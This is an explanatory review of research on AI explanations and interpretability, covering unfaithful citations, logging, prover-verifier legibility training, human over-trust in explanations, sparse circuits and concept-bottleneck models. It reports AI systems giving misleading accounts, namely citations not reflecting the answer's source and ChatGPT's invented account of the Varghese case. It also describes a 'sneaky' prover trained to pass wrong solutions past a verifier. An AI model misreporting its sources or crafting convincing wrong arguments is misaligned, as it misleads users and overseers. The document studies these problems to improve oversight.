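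The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name, here Uganda, appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on that decision. It should have been if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there. When the researchers made the components that promote citing 20% stronger, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, and its answers hardly changed.

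Citing therefore seems partly separate from answering, at least in this small model. The study doesn't establish how often citations are unfaithful, because the researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers.

A developer without access to the model's internals can run a rougher test by changing the document to name another city. If the model still answers "Kampala" and cites the document, the answer did not come from it.

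*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activity to detect citations that don't support their sentences. In long reports by the same Llama model, 107 of 572 citations were unsupported. The best detector caught about two thirds of these, but only a third of its warnings were right. Correct citations tended to coincide with stronger activity in the parts of the network that store knowledge. Dassen and colleagues interpret this as the model's stored knowledge agreeing with the document, but the same pattern would appear if the model cited correctly mainly when it already knew the fact.

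The paper's introduction also includes a deliberately false citation, to Shakespeare's sonnets, which the paper reveals at the end to show how easily even expert readers trust a reference.

### What a log can establish

Stated reasons, arguments and citations are text that a model writes. A log can be more reliable, because an ordinary program records each component's inputs and outputs. If the program records all of them, the log accurately shows what passed between components, even when every model in the system is opaque.

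A log can expose some confabulations immediately. For example, a log showing no query to Westlaw or LexisNexis would have contradicted ChatGPT's account of where *Varghese* came from.

It can also show which component caused a fault. Suppose a system with a search engine, a writer and a reviewer cites *Varghese* in its final answer. If the case is among the search results, the fault lies in the database or the search. If it first appears in the writer's draft or the reviewer's revision, that component invented it. An engineer can then run the component again on the same input, or replace it and see whether the error disappears. Pavlíček and colleagues traced the Tribunal's verdicts to its auditor by changing the model in each role separately.

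However, a log records what a component received without showing what it used or why the writer invented a case. Users may also see only part of the record. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the original text.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

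Developers can also give up on a true account of how a model found its answer and ask for an argument that others can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this quality legibility. They trained two models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems with known answers:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is right.
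2. A larger model, the prover, plays two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for wrong solutions that do.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, become training material for the next verifier, and the cycle repeats.

People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers trained the prover only to get right answers, its solutions became hard to follow and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). With the new method, people judged solutions about as well as they had before training, but the model gained only half as much accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the model got 60% of answers right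 with this method, instead of 80%.

Kim and Lee tried a modular remedy in which one model solves the problem and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. The pair scored 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

A translated solution also doesn't show how the system reached its answer. That may not matter in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how someone found it. It matters a great deal for bias, because a hiring system could give checkable reasons for rejecting an applicant even if the applicant's sex was the deciding factor.

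### What readers do with explanations

A wrong explanation can be worse than none. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people check claims using either a language model's explanations or a search engine. People relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues cite the study as evidence that readers did worse with a convincing wrong explanation than with none, and that retrieved passages were the safer aid.

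Palod and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on people who had finished high school. They were asked to judge a model's answers to science and mathematics problems that most participants could not solve. Half of the answers were wrong. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
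|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures only partly support this, since the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by about two. People who saw arguments on both sides, as in a short debate, accepted the fewest wrong answers. Each group had only 25 people, who judged eight answers each, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

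Other experiments also had mixed results on whether explanations improve people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions without making their decisions clearly more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, were right 72.5% of the time with a model's explanations and 48.5% with its predictions alone. The model was right only 60% of the time, so people were not just copying it.

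The difference may lie in what readers can check. An LSAT question usually contains everything needed to check an explanation, while most of Palod and colleagues' participants lacked the knowledge to check the explanations they saw. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, cited in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), that explanations rarely improve people's decisions because they rarely help people verify the answer. A lawyer can check a passage from a court decision against the linked full text, even if the model attached the passage after reaching its answer.

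## Can the network itself be built from readable parts?

A log records what passes between the models in a system, but not what happens inside each one. To explain why a model wrote *Varghese*, an engineer would need a network whose internal parts have functions that people can name.

In *Does current AI represent a dead end?*, Eerke Boiten argues that nobody should use current neural networks for serious purposes, because engineers can test them only as a whole. Boiten is a professor of cyber security who worked for 20 years on mathematical methods of verifying software. Ordinary software is compositional, which means people can understand a system from what its parts do and how they fit together. For example, a programmer can test a payroll program's tax calculation on its own and reuse it elsewhere.

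Boiten sees no readable parts in a large network. There are far too many possible inputs to test, and one right answer shows only that the model can answer correctly, because the next sample may differ. Retraining to fix one error may cause others that nobody notices. Boiten would still accept networks as components of larger systems if those systems can reliably detect the networks' errors. He would also welcome networks made of readable parts, though he expects them to be hard to build.

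### Separating language from thought

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) suggests where to divide a network. It distinguishes formal competence, which covers grammar and word meaning, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language to achieve things in the world. Functional competence also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. The citation to *Varghese* showed formal competence but not functional competence, since it had the right form but referred to no real case.

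The human brain handles language and thought with separate networks, and Mahowald and colleagues expect that successful language models will need a similar division. Engineers could build it in, for example by connecting a language model to a separate memory or reasoning program. Or they could train a single network under conditions that lead its parts to specialise, which the researchers call emergent modularity.

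### Mixtures of experts

One design that encourages specialisation is already common. In a mixture of experts, some layers of the network contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In a typical version, the router gives each expert i a score sᵢ, keeps the k highest scores and converts them into weights:

gᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (sum of e^(sⱼ) over the k chosen experts)

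The layer's output is the sum of gᵢ × Eᵢ(x) over the chosen experts, where x is the list of numbers representing the token at that point and Eᵢ(x) is expert i's output for x.

Suppose four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and k is 2. The first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If they compute 10 and 20 for one of the numbers in the output, the layer passes on 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 20 = 12.7. The layer doesn't run the other two experts on this token, which saves computation. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that developers adopted mixtures of experts largely for this efficiency.

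The experts don't necessarily specialise by subject. Mistral AI found in 2024 that the router in its Mixtral model sent scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts to nearly the same mix of experts. The router's choices depended more on syntax, such as the indentation in program code. In OLMoE, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2025, some experts did specialise in subjects such as code or scientific papers. OLMoE has 64 experts in each layer and Mixtral has eight, so using more experts per layer may help them specialise by subject.

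Efficiency can work against readability. Developers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly, so that no expert becomes a bottleneck. If half the training text is English prose and each of eight experts must process an eighth of the tokens, at least four experts have to share the prose. Each layer also has its own experts, so a token passes through dozens of them. Each expert is an ordinary opaque network.

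Developers can instead choose how the experts divide the work. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues in which training experts to specialise like brain networks made the model easier to interpret and steer while preserving its reasoning performance.

### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to make the network's connections simple enough to read. In an ordinary "dense" network, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron interacts with many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

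The researchers measured readability with 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, freezing every other neuron at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Disabling only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task.

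In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

A second circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting an error that nobody had looked for is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible description.

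Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the leading ones. They fully examined only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

A sparse model might still help people study a dense one. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained a sparse model to match an existing dense one, and trained "bridges" to translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that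 people can explain a substantial fraction of a sparse model's remaining weights one at a time, which isn't true of dense models.

### Predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck leaves most of the network unchanged but makes the final prediction depend on a layer of named concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 for classifiers. A bird classifier, for instance, first predicts features such as wing colour, then uses them to predict the species.

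The company Guide Labs applied the idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters, described in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026). A technical paper, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains how it works. Software extracted topic tags from millions of documents and grouped them into 33,732 concepts, which a language model named. Another model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text with these concepts. Steerling learned to predict the labels along with the text, and it calculates the score of each possible token as a sum:

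score = named concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The model developed the roughly 100,000 discovered concepts itself, and they have no human names. The residual is whatever remains. When Steerling was asked about putting all one's savings into one stock, the named concepts behind part of its answer included "Risk and Danger" (0.017) and "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011), but also "Small Number Representations" (0.0085).

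These are average scores on seven standard tests:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% |

The table can't support Guide Labs' conclusion that readability did not reduce capability, because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation and different training data. In a fairer test, the company compared small models with and without the concept layer and found a small performance penalty that did not grow with size. But the concept layer makes up 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and only 4% of Steerling, so the smallest models were at an unusual disadvantage, which makes the penalty at larger sizes hard to estimate.

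At release, Guide Labs reported that over 84% of the contribution to each token came from concepts. This figure combines named and discovered concepts, and training pushes the discovered ones to capture whatever the named ones miss. A model could therefore have a high total and still rely heavily on concepts nobody has named.

People found the names sensible. Annotators saw the words most strongly associated with a concept and rated possible names from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The library's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less. In an earlier stage, however, 17% of the annotators' individual ratings marked a word list as incoherent or noisy. The study did not test whether Steerling uses each concept as its name suggests.

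A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. This is partly wrong, because the score is an exact sum and removing a concept's contribution changes it. But the concept layer covers only the last step. The other 96% of the parameters form an ordinary network, and the sum doesn't show why that network activated "Risk and Danger".

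A concept can also carry information that its name doesn't cover, a problem called leakage. To limit it, Guide Labs replaced some of the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels during training. Guide Labs phased out this replacement in the last stage of training because the labels aren't available when people use the model. Leakage could have returned during that stage.

The release also advertises tracing each output to training data, but according to the technical paper, the system only retrieves passages that resemble the output. Guide Labs acknowledges that this doesn't show what caused the output. A similar passage may have had no influence on the answer, like a citation attached afterwards.

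### Modules that nobody designed

Han and colleagues at MIT looked for specialised parts in six ordinary models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task had pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the change of answer and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

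Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers replaced their activity with activity from the other problem in the pair, then measured accuracy on all the other tasks.

| Domain of the altered neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
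|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Altering the language neurons produced grammatical errors but largely preserved the reasoning, while altering the physical-reasoning neurons impaired the reasoning but largely preserved the grammar. GPT-2, an old model that could not do the reasoning tasks, separated only language from everything else. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, had also looked for a division between formal and functional abilities. Han and colleagues describe the result of that study as some degree of separation.

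So this kind of modularity can develop without engineers building it in. Han and colleagues suggest it develops because separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with each other. Predicting the end of a detective novel, for example, may require working out a suspect's motive and a bullet's path at the same time.

The finding contradicts Boiten's claim that networks have no internal structure related to what they do, but his practical objection remains. An overlap of 12.9% means that even two tasks in the same domain rely mostly on different neurons, so "physical reasoning" is a loose cluster without a clear boundary, and nobody can take it out and test it alone. A domain is also much broader than the jobs an engineer would want to inspect, such as recalling a court decision.

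### Training the modules deliberately

*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) encourages clearer divisions within an ordinary dense network. The method splits the network's weights into groups and checks how training on each subject would change each group. If several subjects would change a group in similar ways, it assigns the group mainly to a shared module, the only module that learns from every subject. If one subject would have a large effect that differs from the others, the group goes mainly to that subject's module.

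The researchers applied the method to models with 160 million, 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The two larger models had modules for general text, code, mathematics, biomedicine, law and reasoning. To measure specialisation, they removed one module at a time. In the largest model, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 18% on the module's own subject and less than 1% on the others (calculated from the published losses). With randomly assigned modules, the increases were about 3% and 1%.

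CORTEX showed no general loss of capability. It scored higher than the best competing method, often a mixture of experts, in nine of 12 comparisons on standard tests. With the 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 82.8% on biomedical questions against 79.5%, but 66.4% on general knowledge against 67.3%.

This partly answers Boiten's worry about repairs, because an engineer could try retraining only the legal module and then check that the model's handling of other subjects hasn't changed. But CORTEX needs training text labelled by subject, and its modules still depend on the shared one. We also can't tell how a group of weights arrives at a citation just from knowing that it handles law.

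### Do readable parts reduce hallucination or bias?

Making a network readable doesn't by itself make it more accurate. OpenAI's sparse models failed on long lists just as dense ones did, and both kinds were poor at predicting largely the same tokens. Han and colleagues found specialised neurons in six models, including Llama 3.1 70B, which still tended towards stereotypes when Chen and colleagues tested it.

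The most direct evidence on hallucination comes from the study of answering and abstaining by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues. They found the components responsible for this behavior in ordinary networks, and a small added network could use information from those components to better determine when the model should answer. The improvement came from the added network, but it depended on finding the components first.

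Named concepts would probably help less with an invented fact. A model like Steerling might trace *Varghese* to concepts such as aviation law and court decisions, but a real citation on the same point would activate the same concepts. Most concepts in the library describe a passage's topic, and a hallucination is usually on topic.

Luthra argues that modules which check one another's predictions could treat a hallucination as a provisional guess and correct it before it reaches the user. In a system that describes pictures, for example, the visual module could reject an object that the language module predicted without visual evidence. But Luthra's experiment measured how stable a model's internal features were, not how often it hallucinated.

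Bias looks better suited to this kind of editing, because it often involves a named attribute. Steerling's concepts include references to demographic groups, so an engineer could see whether one of them contributed to a hiring recommendation and suppress it, which would be much like switching on a removable debiasing part. Information about an applicant's sex could still pass through the discovered concepts or the residual, because the training discourages only simple, linear overlap with the named concepts. Meng and colleagues also warn that specialised modules may reinforce biases in their training data.

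Edits can also have side effects. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept related to publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The company fixed this by reducing only the scores of words that the concept promotes. Adding concepts was harder. In an early version of Steerling, about a third of the concepts tested did not respond at any strength. Adding a concept brought it into the text more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). Later training raised the scores for added concepts to 1.25 and 1.06.

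Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) demonstrates the same approach on harmful outputs, such as instructions for making explosives. An engineer identifies the concepts behind such an output and suppresses them without retraining the model. This shows how a repair might work, but measuring its effect on bias would require many matched cases, including some in which the suppressed attribute is relevant.

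Researchers could directly test whether readability reduces either fault by giving the same questions to two models that are identical except that one has a concept layer. For its scaling study, Guide Labs trained nearly matched sets of small models and compared how well they predict text. Researchers could also test such models on factual questions and on BBQ, though models that small would get many of the factual questions wrong with or without the layer.
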